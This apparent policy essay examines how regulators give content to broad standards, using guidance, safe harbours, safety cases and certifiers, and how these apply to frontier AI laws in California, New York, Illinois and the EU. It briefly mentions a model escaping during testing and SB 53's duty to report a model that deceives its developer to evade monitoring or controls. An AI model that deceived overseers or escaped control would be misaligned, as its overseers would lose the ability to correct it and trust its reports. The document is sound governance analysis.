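A regulator can keep a broad standard and still tell firms much of what it requires. It can publish advice, answer questions, or promise to take no action against firms that take certain steps. Promising more gives firms more certainty but leaves the regulator less freedom. Suppose a law requires frontier developers to have "adequate safeguards against misuse", and a developer wants to release a model that is very good at biology and programming. When the law takes effect, neither the developer nor the regulator knows exactly what counts as adequate.

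### Guidance and advance answers

A regulator can most easily make a standard predictable by publishing guidance on what it thinks the standard means. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) lists measures against misuse that such guidance might cover: restricting who can use a model, filtering dangerous requests and answers, keeping usage logs, and staying ready to withdraw the model quickly. From such a list, a developer can learn what kinds of safeguards the regulator has in mind, but not how much of each is enough. The regulator can usually rewrite guidance whenever it likes, but after *Fox* an American regulator would be unwise to punish a firm for doing what the old version allowed.

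The Financial Services Authority (FSA), Britain's main financial regulator until 2013, let the industry write some of the guidance. Black (2010), in *The Rise, Fall and Fate of Principles Based Regulation*, explains that the FSA could "confirm" a trade association's reading of one of its broad principles. A firm that followed the confirmed reading could use it as a "shield" against enforcement, and the FSA promised not to use it as a "sword" against firms that did something else. The danger is that a trade association will write down whatever its members already do. Officials can also abuse guidance by treating it as binding without putting it through the procedure for making a rule.

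A firm that needs more than general advice can ask the regulator about its own plans. The FTC gives advisory opinions on a firm's proposed conduct. It can withdraw an opinion, but it will not pursue a firm that relied on it in good faith in the meantime, if the firm disclosed all the facts and stops promptly. A no-action letter from the SEC's staff gives less protection. The staff write that they would not recommend enforcement if the firm does what it described, but the letter does not bind the commissioners or prevent an investor from suing.

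An advance answer depends on the facts the firm supplies, and the firm has reason to describe its plans flatteringly. The answer also goes out of date quickly if the product keeps changing. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau gave a no-action letter to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. In 2022 Upstart wanted to add many new variables to its model, and it asked the Bureau to end the letter rather than wait for the Bureau to review them. AI developers would have the same problem because they update their models often.

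### Settlements read as precedent

When a regulator settles a case with one firm, other firms read the terms for clues about how it will apply the standard. The law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog argued in 2014 that the FTC's privacy settlements had come to work much like a body of court decisions, because the lawyers who advise companies studied them the same way.

A settlement does not bind the regulator in its dealings with other firms, and a court may give its terms little weight, as the Third Circuit did in *Wyndham*. The regulator also chooses which companies to pursue, so it can start with small ones that cannot afford a trial, collect strict terms that no judge has tested, and then expect larger companies to meet them.

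### Presumptions and safe harbours

EU law requires toys to be safe, which is a broad standard. If a toymaker follows the published European technical standards, officials must presume that the toy meets the safety requirements those standards cover. An official who still thinks the toy is dangerous has to show why.

How much a presumption helps a company depends on who would have to prove what without it. In an American negligence case, the injured person already has to prove that the company was careless, so a presumption that the company was careful changes less than it appears to, though it may help the company end a weak case early. A presumption would help a British employer accused of running an unsafe workplace far more, because the employer otherwise has to prove that it could not reasonably have done more.

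A safe harbour goes further and protects a firm that meets its conditions even if someone could prove that the firm should have done more. American companies must register shares before they sell them to the public, but the statute exempts sales "not involving any public offering". Companies found it hard to tell which sales qualified, so the SEC wrote a safe harbour, now called Rule 506(b). A company may sell to any number of wealthy or professional investors and up to 35 others if it does not advertise and meets some further conditions. If it misses a condition, it can still argue that the statute exempts the sale.

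Everything depends on where the regulator puts the line. The railroad in the earlier example could not predict what a jury would require, so it chose level 3, which was too careful and cost it $32,700 a year. Here is what it would do if a safe harbour protected it from all claims:

- **At level 2**, it would spend $20,000 and take the amount of care that is best for the railroad and the farmers together.
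- **At level 1**, it would spend $10,000, burn $60,000 worth of wheat and pay for none of it, which is worse than having no safe harbour.
- **At level 4**, it would ignore the offer, because $40,000 is more than it expects to pay already.

Firms have good reason to lobby for a safe harbour and then for easy conditions. By granting one, the regulator gives up the power to respond when a protected firm causes a harm that nobody foresaw when writing the conditions.

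### Turning the principle into a rule

The regulator can also replace the principle, or part of it, with a rule. Firms then know exactly what to do, and the regulator cannot ask for more until it changes the rule.

Rules about AI can go out of date quickly. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024, would have covered models whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. At about the same time, OpenAI released o1, which did better than earlier models because it spent longer working on a question before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, point out that the smaller o1-mini outperformed many frontier models at coding and mathematics and almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. They also show that the operations are hard to count. Somebody has to decide whether to include a failed training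 run, or the computing used to generate training data, and a developer near the threshold would favour whichever answer kept its model below it.

Here is how "adequate safeguards against misuse" might change as the regulator commits itself further:

| Device | What the developer learns | What it still has to guess |
|---|---|---|
| Principle alone | Only the words of the law | Almost everything |
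| Guidance | It should filter dangerous requests, keep logs and close abusive accounts | How good each measure has to be |
| Advance opinion | The filter it described is good enough for this model | Whether the answer covers the next update |
| Settlement | A competitor had to add a second filter and check its logs daily | Whether a different model needs the same |
| Presumption | Officials will presume that it complies if it passes an approved test | Whether someone can prove its safeguards inadequate anyway |
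| Safe harbour | Nobody can penalise or sue it over misuse if it passes the test | Whether it has met every condition |
| Rule | It must block 98% of the dangerous requests in a set test | Very little |

The rule is the clearest of these, but developers who obey it may not be equally safe. Suppose two developers each block 98% of dangerous requests, and every attempt has the same independent chance of getting through. One allows unlimited attempts, so somebody who tries 50 times has a 64% chance of getting a dangerous answer. The other closes an account after three blocked requests, which cuts the chance to about 6% for anyone who cannot open a new account. Both developers obey the rule, so the regulator could object to the unlimited attempts only if it had also kept the principle.

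A developer could also train its filter on the test questions, so that the filter does well on those but misses others. Keeping the questions secret would help, but the developer would then be less sure whether it would pass.

### Making the firm write the plan

A regulator that does not know what good practice looks like can require each firm to work out its own practices and write them down. Coglianese and Lazer (2003), in *Management-Based Regulation*, distinguish this approach from laws that prescribe a technology or require a particular result. They expect it to work best where firms differ too much for one technical rule to suit them all and where results are hard to measure. Frontier AI seems to fit, since nobody can directly measure the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened.

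Meat inspection is a clear example. American inspectors used to look at carcasses and smell them, which does not reveal bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began to require meat and poultry plants to list the hazards at each stage of production, find the points where they could control those hazards, set a limit at each point, and decide how to check that the limit was met. A plant that cooks chicken might choose the oven, set a minimum temperature, record the temperature every half hour, and hold back any batch that fell short. The plant picks the number and does not need approval first, but it breaks the law if its plan falls short of the government's requirements or if it ships contaminated food. This turns a vague duty to make safe food into a temperature that an inspector can check before anyone eats the chicken.

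Regulators can easily get the incentives wrong, particularly if they enforce plans without requiring firms to make any. Coglianese and Lazer give an example. A firm thinks there is a 10% chance that a planning exercise will reveal a change that saves it $1 million. The exercise is worth $100,000 to the firm on average, so the firm will plan if planning costs less than that. Now suppose there is also a 10% chance that the exercise will reveal a measure that helps the public but costs the firm $2 million, and that the regulator will force the firm to adopt it. The average value becomes

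0.1 × $1,000,000 − 0.1 × $2,000,000 = −$100,000

and the firm will not plan at all. The public also loses the improvements that the firm would have found and made voluntarily.

Frontier developers' safety frameworks began as voluntary documents. If a regulator held each developer only to its own promises, the developer that promised the least would face the least risk of enforcement. The law therefore also has to require a plan and specify what it must cover.

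Requiring companies to plan can change what they do even if they don't have to follow the plan. Massachusetts requires companies that use toxic chemicals to look for ways of using less, but lets them ignore what they find. In one survey, about 80% of facilities had carried out at least some of the projects they identified. But many of those projects probably saved money, which precautions against a catastrophe often won't do. Coglianese and Nash conclude in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that such methods deserve more use but are unlikely to be reliable enough to become the main approach to protecting the environment.

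### Making the firm justify a practice before it starts

British safety law combines a very broad standard with a duty to prove compliance in advance. Since 1974 employers have had to protect people "so far as is reasonably practicable", and regulators speak of reducing a risk to "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. The courts had already settled what "reasonably practicable" means in *Edwards v National Coal Board* (1949), after part of a mine roadway collapsed and killed a miner. An employer must take a precaution unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it removes.

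Suppose an oil company could install a fire barrier on an offshore platform for £5 million, and the barrier would save one life on average over the platform's working life. If officials value that at £2 million, a plain comparison of costs and benefits would let the company leave the barrier out. Under ALARP, officials might treat a cost of up to three times the benefit, or £6 million, as proportionate, so the company would have to install the barrier. The multiplier has no fixed value, and officials expect a larger one where the danger is greater.

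In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, Britain began requiring each offshore operator to write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that an installation is safe enough. The operator has to identify what could cause a major accident, describe its precautions and explain why the remaining risk is as low as reasonably practicable. It may not operate the installation until the regulator has accepted the safety case.

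The operator cannot tell from the words "reasonably practicable" whether it must install the fire barrier. But before it pumps any oil, it has to take a position on the barrier in its safety case and defend it, and an official has to accept or reject the argument. Both sides then know what the standard requires on that platform, and inspectors can compare the platform with the safety case. An operator that has no evidence about a danger will struggle to get its safety case accepted, whereas ignorance may help a firm in a lawsuit.

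A safety case can still be worthless if nobody reads it critically. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review in 2009 found that the people who prepared and checked it had missed the dangers that led to the fire. They had assumed that an aircraft with decades of service must be safe, and had treated the document as a formality.

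### Principle-based regulation in Britain

Before the financial crisis, the FSA was the best-known defender of regulation by broad principles. It had 11 principles for businesses, one of which required "due skill, care and diligence", but it supplemented them with several thousand pages of rules.

The FSA gave sensible reasons for relying on principles, as Black reports. Detailed rules went out of date and had not stopped firms from selling people unsuitable products. Senior managers could read 11 principles but not the whole rulebook, and a long rulebook encouraged firms to follow its letter and ignore its purpose. Politicians had another reason to like the approach, because London was competing with New York for financial business.

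Northern Rock, a mortgage lender, raised much of its money by borrowing in financial markets. Those markets froze in August 2007, and in September customers queued outside its branches to withdraw their savings. The FSA's internal auditors published their findings in 2008. The FSA had intended its monitoring of the bank to be "close and continuous", but Black says it was remote and ad hoc in practice. The rest of the FSA believed its supervisors were watching the bank far more closely than they were.

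Defenders of principles argue that these findings describe a failure of supervision. Nothing in the 11 principles stopped the FSA from asking how Northern Rock would pay its bills if the markets closed. Detailed rules did not save the bank either. In June 2007 the FSA approved Northern Rock's use of its own risk models under the detailed international rules on capital, and a month later the bank announced a larger dividend. After the crisis the FSA kept all 11 principles but changed how it supervised large banks. It increased its supervisory staff by 30%, involved senior people in decisions about the largest banks, and began to question whether a bank's business made sense, whereas earlier it had mostly checked that the bank had proper procedures and reporting lines.

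The defence is largely right about Northern Rock, but it understates how much the principles contributed to the failure. Hector Sants, the FSA's chief executive, said afterwards that a principles-based approach "does not work with individuals who have no principles". Adair Turner, who became the FSA's chairman in 2008, told Parliament that the regulator had worked under a widespread belief that markets correct themselves, and under political pressure to be less intrusive. Broad principles suited that attitude because they left the first judgment to the bank, and someone at the FSA then had to be willing and able to disagree with it.

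Black (2008), in *Forms and Paradoxes of Principles Based Regulation*, argues that principles can help build trust between a regulator and firms, but only where the core of that trust already exists. Punishing every mistake would not make up for a lack of trust, because firms would then demand detailed rules to protect themselves, and those rules would gradually replace the principles. The remaining option is for the regulator to employ enough capable people to check firms' judgments. This makes principles expensive to enforce, although governments often adopt them hoping to regulate more cheaply.

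### Principles first for frontier AI

Schuett and colleagues brought these ideas to frontier AI. They make three recommendations:

1. Governments should at first require developers to follow broad principles, such as keeping risks at "an acceptable level", and write rules only where they already know enough. They could already list the information that developers must report, for example.
2. Regulators and independent experts should watch closely how developers apply the principles. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, and some officials might work permanently in developers' offices.
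3. Governments should urgently hire people who can judge whether a developer's practices are good enough.

They expect the law to become more detailed as people learn what works, but American nuclear regulation moved in the opposite direction, from detailed rules written by the government's own experts towards principles.

The recommendations rest on seven assumptions, and Schuett and colleagues accept that a more detailed approach might be better if any of them is wrong. Some evidence on these assumptions has emerged since 2024. Reasoning models like o1 quickly spread to nearly every frontier developer, which made training computation a poorer guide to danger. It also matters who can investigate when something goes wrong. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated OpenAI's Hugging Face incident, an attack involving one of OpenAI's models. According to *California is deciding who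 may verify AI*, METR used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free, and relied on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack.

| Assumption | What later events suggest |
|---|---|
| The risks are poorly understood and change quickly | Stronger: reasoning models upset a proposed legal threshold within a year |
| Many safety practices are still new | Stronger: California has given officials until 2028 to set criteria for choosing expert auditors |
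| Developers are best placed to invent better practices | Probably still true, since outsiders depend on developers for access |
| Developers' incentives differ from the public's | Little changed, and the assumption could support either approach |
| Regulators lack expertise and information | Stronger: even an experienced outside group relied on OpenAI's help |
| Regulators can judge practices more easily than they can write rules | Still unproven for AI, and the record in banking is discouraging |
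| Developers can cope with legal uncertainty | Probably true of legal fees, less clearly true of long investments |

The sixth assumption, that regulators can judge a safety case, matters most, because if they cannot, a law based on principles leaves developers to regulate themselves. The FSA's supervisors did not challenge Northern Rock in time, and the Federal Reserve's examiners found 31 problems at Silicon Valley Bank without forcing it to fix the one that destroyed it. Both agencies knew far more about banks than any government yet knows about frontier AI. Finding a hole in someone else's argument does seem easier than writing a complete set of rules, but the fifth assumption makes the sixth less likely to hold, because a regulator that lacks expertise and information will struggle to judge a safety case. The third recommendation is therefore urgent, and a government that adopted only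 the first would have the weakest part of the plan.

A company worth many billions of dollars can pay lawyers to interpret a vague law, but it still cannot be sure before training that the regulator will accept its safeguards. The regulator, in turn, may hesitate to reject an expensive finished model. Reviewing the safety case in stages, starting before training, would help both the company and the regulator.

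### Licensed private certifiers

If governments cannot hire enough experts, they might license private organisations to do the judging. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a system in which a government commission licenses several competing certifiers. A developer may choose one and submit to its safety standards and yearly audits. In exchange, nobody can sue the developer in tort when a customer misuses its model to hurt someone.

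The protection does not cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or harm from the developer's own use of a model, such as when the model escapes during testing. Ball also suggests a weaker version in which the full protection stops at a certain level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, the developer might get only a presumption of reasonable care, or no protection at all.

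The case for the safe harbour is that AI will become a basic service like electricity or the telephone. The victims of a telephone fraud cannot sue the telephone company, and Ball thinks juries would do a poor job of setting the first safety standards for such a technology. But a telephone company does not listen to calls and could not easily stop the fraud, while a developer that runs its own model can often detect a dangerous request and refuse it, which weakens the comparison. Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025), in *Catastrophic Liability*, prefer a comparison with nuclear power, where an operator with poor security remains liable for the harm intruders cause.

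Developers would also be tempted to choose the most lenient certifier. Ball's answer is that the commission can revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it certified then loses protection at once. A careful developer would therefore avoid a certifier with careless clients. But the commission may find this threat too destructive to carry out, like the FDIC's power to end a bank's deposit insurance. If most of the leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose all of them to lawsuits because of one developer's accident, so the certifier might reasonably conclude that the commission would never do it.

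Capture is harder to prevent, given how many experts have ties to the developers. Ball suggests making certifiers' staff sell any shares in developers and limiting how many staff can come from the industry. Certifiers would still depend on a few very large clients for their income. Credit rating agencies had a similar problem before 2008, because the banks that created mortgage securities paid them for the ratings. The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission found that 83% of the mortgage securities to which Moody's gave its top rating in 2006 were later downgraded.

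#### What California enacted

California has tried to put a version of this idea into law, but the legal protection shrank as the bill was revised. Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow when he wrote the proposal, sponsored the bill, SB 813. The law firm Pillsbury described an early version in which certification gave developers a defence against claims for injury or property damage, except in cases of intentional misconduct. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) describes a version in which certification created a rebuttable presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom planned to bring it back with a different kind of legal protection. An analysis for the California Legislature listed both the state's Chamber of Commerce and its Consumer Attorneys, which usually take opposite sides in lawsuits,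 among the bill's opponents.

The governor signed the final version of SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The text posted on GovBuddy (*SB 813*, 2026) contains no safe harbour or presumption. A state agency has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for designating expert auditors, which the law calls independent verification organisations. Developers do not have to use these auditors. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit under a standard identified through this process is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case.

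The law also lets a developer pay its own auditor at market rates, as long as the payment does not depend on the result. That rules out paying for a favourable result, but an auditor that wants the same client next year still has a reason to be lenient. Without a safe harbour, developers have less reason to volunteer for an audit, though they might do so to reassure customers or to have evidence to show a jury.

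Other states are moving cautiously. In April 2026 Virginia's governor signed a law ordering a study of independent verification, according to Fathom (2026). Connecticut's legislature has passed a bill with a voluntary pilot programme, which Fathom also supported.

### Voluntary standards in negligence cases

A published standard can affect a lawsuit even if no statute mentions it. American courts deciding whether a company was careless often consider what others in the industry do and what professional bodies recommend. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary AI standards therefore already carry some legal force. Their main example is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A developer that ignored the framework might have to explain to a jury why it did less than a well-known public document recommended.

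Someone who follows common practice can still be held liable. In 1928 two tugboats lost their barges in a storm off the coast of New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so their captains missed the weather reports that would have sent them to shelter. Few tug owners supplied receivers at the time. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court still held the owner liable, because a receiver cost very little compared with the cargo it could save. Judge Learned Hand wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a new device.

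The case makes it harder for an industry to protect itself by agreeing on low standards, which is useful where only a few developers set the normal practice. It also limits how much certainty a voluntary standard can provide. Kierans and colleagues want to give developers more certainty through certification linked to a cap on liability, modeled on the Price-Anderson Act for nuclear power. Without such a law, a developer that had followed every recommendation in the NIST framework would still have to persuade a jury, after the harm, that those recommendations were sufficient.

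## The standards in the frontier AI laws now in force

Lawmakers in California and New York tried to forbid the release of frontier models that pose an unreasonable risk, but neither state has such a ban today. California's governor vetoed the bill in 2024, and New York replaced its ban three months after the governor signed it. Both states instead require each large developer to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk. Illinois copied this approach in 2026 and added a yearly audit. The European Union kept a broad duty to reduce risk and gave officials the power to take a model off the market.

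As of December 2026, only the Californian and European duties bind developers. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Illinois, developers must register from the same day, but the duties to have a framework and an audit begin a year later.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What is the standard? | Write, publish and follow your own framework | The same, described "in detail" | The same as California's, plus a yearly audit | "Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks" |
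| Who gives it content? | The developer, then a court | The developer, a new state office, then a court | The developer, an auditor it hires, then a court | The developer, a Code of Practice, the Commission, then the EU courts |
| When does anyone judge it? | After a suspected breach | After a suspected breach | At each audit and after a suspected breach | At any time, including before harm |
| Can anyone stop a release? | Nobody, under the Act itself | Nobody on safety grounds | Nobody on safety grounds | The Commission can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled |
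| What is the largest fine? | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | $1 million, then $3 million per later violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

Developers can at least work out whether these laws apply to them. The three states put their main duties on companies that have more than $500 million in yearly revenue and have used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train a model. The EU presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk", its term for large-scale dangers from the most capable models.

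These thresholds are rules, and they have the weakness that o1-mini exposed in SB 1047. California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), settles part of the counting problem by including the computation a developer uses to fine-tune a model after its first training run, though it does not mention failed runs. It also requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions. The department must consider how easily developers could tell, before they start training, whether the law will cover them.

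### The bans that did not survive

California's vetoed SB 1047 would have required developers to take reasonable care to prevent their models from causing catastrophic harm, the same duty that the railroad owes the farmers. The bill would also have applied a similar judgment on the day of release. According to a California legislative committee's *SB53 APCP Analysis* (2025), it would have prohibited developers from releasing or using models that pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophic harms. A new state agency, the Board of Frontier Models, would have overseen them.

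New York's legislature passed a similar ban in June 2025. It barred large developers from deploying a frontier model "if doing so would create an unreasonable risk ...", as quoted by JD Supra. The statute defined critical harm but left the meaning of "unreasonable risk" to later regulations or lawsuits.

That phrase would have been hard to apply. Suppose a developer estimates that its new model has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of helping someone carry out an attack that kills 1,000 people. That averages one death a year, which a society that permits cars and ladders might accept from a very useful product. But many people would refuse to let a private company risk a mass killing, however useful its product was. A developer could not have known which view a judge would take, and the judge could not have relied on earlier cases to decide.

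Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 but objected to it on similar grounds. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". When she signed the bill, she had already agreed on changes with the legislature, and she signed those changes on 27 March 2026.

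New York's amended law no longer forbids deployment that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeals the entire original article, and its replacement does not contain the ban. The law firm Cooley also reports the ban's removal in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A large developer must now write, publish and comply with a framework, as in California.

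One of the changes broadened the law. The original version counted a harm only if it was a "probable consequence" of the developer's actions and those actions were a "substantial factor" in it. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the amendment dropped both conditions. The law now covers foreseeable risks that a model will "materially contribute" to a catastrophe. But this definition mainly determines which risks a developer has to write about and report, so broadening it does less than the old ban would have.

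Both legislatures kept a reference to the earlier approach in their statements of purpose, which say that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but neither law lets anyone fine a developer for failing to do so.

Hochul's objection was reasonable as policy, but the Constitution probably did not require New York to give up the ban. In *Wyndham*, the Third Circuit upheld applying a standard as broad as "unfair" to a company that could have foreseen trouble. A developer that released a model after its own tests showed it coaching novices through making a nerve agent could hardly claim it had no warning. New York could have kept the ban for clear cases like this one and let its new office issue guidance on the rest.

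### How SB 53 binds a developer to its own words

SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does to reduce that risk, how it uses outside testers and how it protects model weights from theft. It must also cover dangers from models that the company uses internally and has not released.

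Suppose a company's framework promises that outside testers will spend four weeks attacking the safeguards of any model that could help a novice make a biological weapon. If the company releases such a model after only two weeks of testing, it has broken the law. California's Attorney General can seek a fine without showing that anyone was hurt, or even that the model was dangerous. The company has in effect written a rule for itself, similar to an order that bank supervisors issue to a single bank. It also has fair notice of what the rule requires, because it chose the wording.

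Other promises are less clear. A framework might promise extra containment for a model that "combines advanced hacking ability with long-term autonomy". The company could then release a model that is excellent at hacking and argue that nobody has shown it can work alone for long enough to count. A court would have to decide after the release what "long-term" meant. Because precise promises are easier to enforce against a company, its lawyers may advise it to make more of its promises vague.

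The fine is also small. If the company in the example earned $50 million by releasing its model two weeks early, the maximum penalty for that violation would be 2% of the gain, and the company would owe it only if the Attorney General found out and won. The threat of bad publicity may be a stronger deterrent. A breach could also help someone who later sues the company for negligence, because SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place.

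SB 53 does not let any official halt a release. The injunctions it provides for protect employees from retaliation when they report dangers. The Attorney General might try to use California's general unfair competition law, which lets courts order a business to stop unlawful practices. Even if that worked, the court would be enforcing the developer's framework and could not block a model's release merely because the model was dangerous.

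#### How officials would find out

The Attorney General also has to learn of a breach. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argued that enforcement would depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's own suspicions. This criticism is largely fair, because SB 53 does not provide for inspections of developers or give an agency the right to test a model. It does protect employees who work on the most serious risks if they report a specific and substantial danger, and large developers must give them an anonymous way to raise concerns inside the company.

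Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally within 15 days. Most kinds of incident that qualify involve actual harm. If thieves copied a frontier model's weights, the developer would not have to report the theft under SB 53 unless it led to a death, an injury or a catastrophe. A worm that escaped from a laboratory and did $10 million of damage to computers might not qualify either, since the threshold for catastrophic property damage is $1 billion.

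The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring or controls, which the developer must report even if nobody has been hurt. This duty applies only if the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Of the incidents on the list, this one is the most likely to give officials a warning in time to act.

### When the framework is weak or the developer rewrites it

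Two companies with equally dangerous models could make different promises. One promises four weeks of outside testing, and the other promises to "consider outside testing where appropriate". If both release their models after two weeks with no outside testing, the first has broken the law, while the second could say that it considered testing and decided against it.

The Attorney General's best reply would be that the second company never had a proper framework. SB 53 also penalises a large developer that fails to publish a "compliant document", and a framework must describe how the company approaches each of the ten subjects. A page of generalities might not meet that requirement. But a company could describe a bad approach in detail and still comply, because SB 53 does not set a maximum level of risk or require any particular safeguard.

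A developer can also change its framework, but if the change is material, it must publish the new version and a justification "within 30 days". The statute does not require anyone to approve the change and sets no test for whether the justification is good, so it would seem to be enough for the developer to say that a competitor has already released a similar model.

The 30 days allowed for publishing changes create another difficulty. Suppose the company with the four-week promise cuts it to one week on Monday, releases its model on Tuesday, and publishes the new framework three weeks later. The Attorney General could argue that the old version was still binding on Tuesday, because the law requires the company to comply with a framework that the public can read. The company would answer that SB 53 plainly allows it to make some changes before publishing them. The company has the better reading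 of the 30-day clause, but the Attorney General's reading better fits the law's purpose.

The company would still have to publish a report on the model by the day of release, summarising its assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. An attentive reader might therefore notice that something had changed. The company also must not mislead the public about whether it follows its framework, though a statement made reasonably and in good faith is not a violation.

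All this makes weakening a framework more embarrassing than when such documents were voluntary, but it does little to stop a company that is willing to accept the embarrassment.

### New York adds an office and Illinois adds an auditor

New York's law is close to California's, but a few differences in wording could matter. New York's requires the framework to describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject, while California's requires only a description of how the developer "approaches" it. Under New York's law, developers must report incidents within 72 hours of having good reason to believe one has occurred, and a second violation can cost $3 million.

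More importantly, New York's law creates an office to interpret it. The office sits inside the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, and large developers must pay for it. It can adopt regulations to implement the law and require more reporting. For example, it could define "in detail" so that developers know in advance how much detail a framework needs. It probably could not set a maximum level of risk, because the law does not contain one.

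Under New York's law, a large developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people. The law does not let the office refuse a statement on the ground that the model is unsafe, as a licensing authority could. A company that fails to file faces a specific penalty of $1,000 a day.

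Illinois has the same filing requirement and fines. It is the first state to require developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The original RAISE Act also required an audit, but New York dropped that requirement along with the ban. The bill passed more easily in Illinois, by 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*).

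Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor must be able to see unredacted documents and must have experience working with experts on frontier model safety. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor reports whether the developer has "substantially complied", describes any material departures and assesses the developer's internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days.

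The auditor checks compliance with the developer's framework, not safety. If the framework promises one week of testing and the developer tests for one week, the auditor can approve it even if a competent expert would have wanted ten weeks. The developer also chooses and pays the auditor, so it has reason to prefer a lenient one.

The audits may still make the standard clearer. An auditor has to decide whether a vague framework describes how the company manages a risk, and will probably do so before any court does. Other developers can then read the published report. In this respect Illinois has improved on confidential bank examinations, provided that the redactions leave enough useful detail.

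### The choices California left to its officials

SB 53's defenders see it as a way to collect evidence for later laws. The fullest account of this view is *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute. The report describes a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions, since they have much of the expertise, and requires them to disclose enough for governments to check their claims.

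The report argues that the law's effect will depend on early decisions by California officials about which companies it should cover, how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort through incident reports. The decision about detail matters most for the problem of weak frameworks. If the Attorney General accepts a few general paragraphs from one developer, others will submit no more than that, but they will write longer frameworks if the first thin one leads to a lawsuit.

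These officials have less power to verify than the report's title suggests. They can read what developers send and penalise false statements, but SB 53 itself does not let them enter a laboratory or run their own tests. Singer and colleagues accept that California needs better ways to evaluate models and enough information about serious incidents. They also say that SB 53 should be followed by further measures to govern advanced AI.

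The report's contributors show how close the ties between experts, officials and developers can be, though these ties don't discredit the report. One member of the writing group now works at the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports, and another works at Anthropic. Dean Ball, who proposed the system of private certifiers, was on the advisory group and is now at OpenAI.

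The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that generally favours free markets, published its own comparison, *Regulating the Frontier*, in October 2026. The paper describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as oversight built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, which fits the statutes well. A state could carry out this oversight perfectly and still be unable to stop a developer from releasing a model that the developer's own published assessment showed to be dangerous.

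### Europe keeps a duty to reduce the risk

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to test it, including by attacking its safeguards, and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The provider must also report serious incidents and ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". These duties have applied to new models since August 2025.

The duty to "mitigate" risk is a standard because the Act does not say how much risk may remain. It applies to the model regardless of what the provider has promised, so a provider that fully followed its own weak framework could still be in breach for not reducing the risk enough.

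#### The Code of Practice

Most of the detail comes from the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary, but developers that sign its safety chapter promise to write a framework, define in advance what level of risk they will accept, and go ahead with a model only if it meets their criteria. They also send the Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time they put the model on the market.

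Signing the Code gives a developer a recognised way to show that it complies, but not immunity. Article 55 lets providers "rely on" the Code until official European technical standards exist. Once they do, a developer that follows them will be presumed to comply, as a toymaker is. A company that follows neither the Code nor the standards has to show that it has other adequate means of complying. Meta declined to sign in 2025, so it has more freedom to choose its methods but has to show that they are adequate.

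Under the Code, the developer writes the first version of its own limits, much as in California. The AI Office can then question whether those limits are good enough, because the developer must also meet the duty in Article 55. A signatory that set its acceptable risk absurdly high would have followed one part of the Code but would risk an investigation into whether it had followed the rest.

#### Restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model

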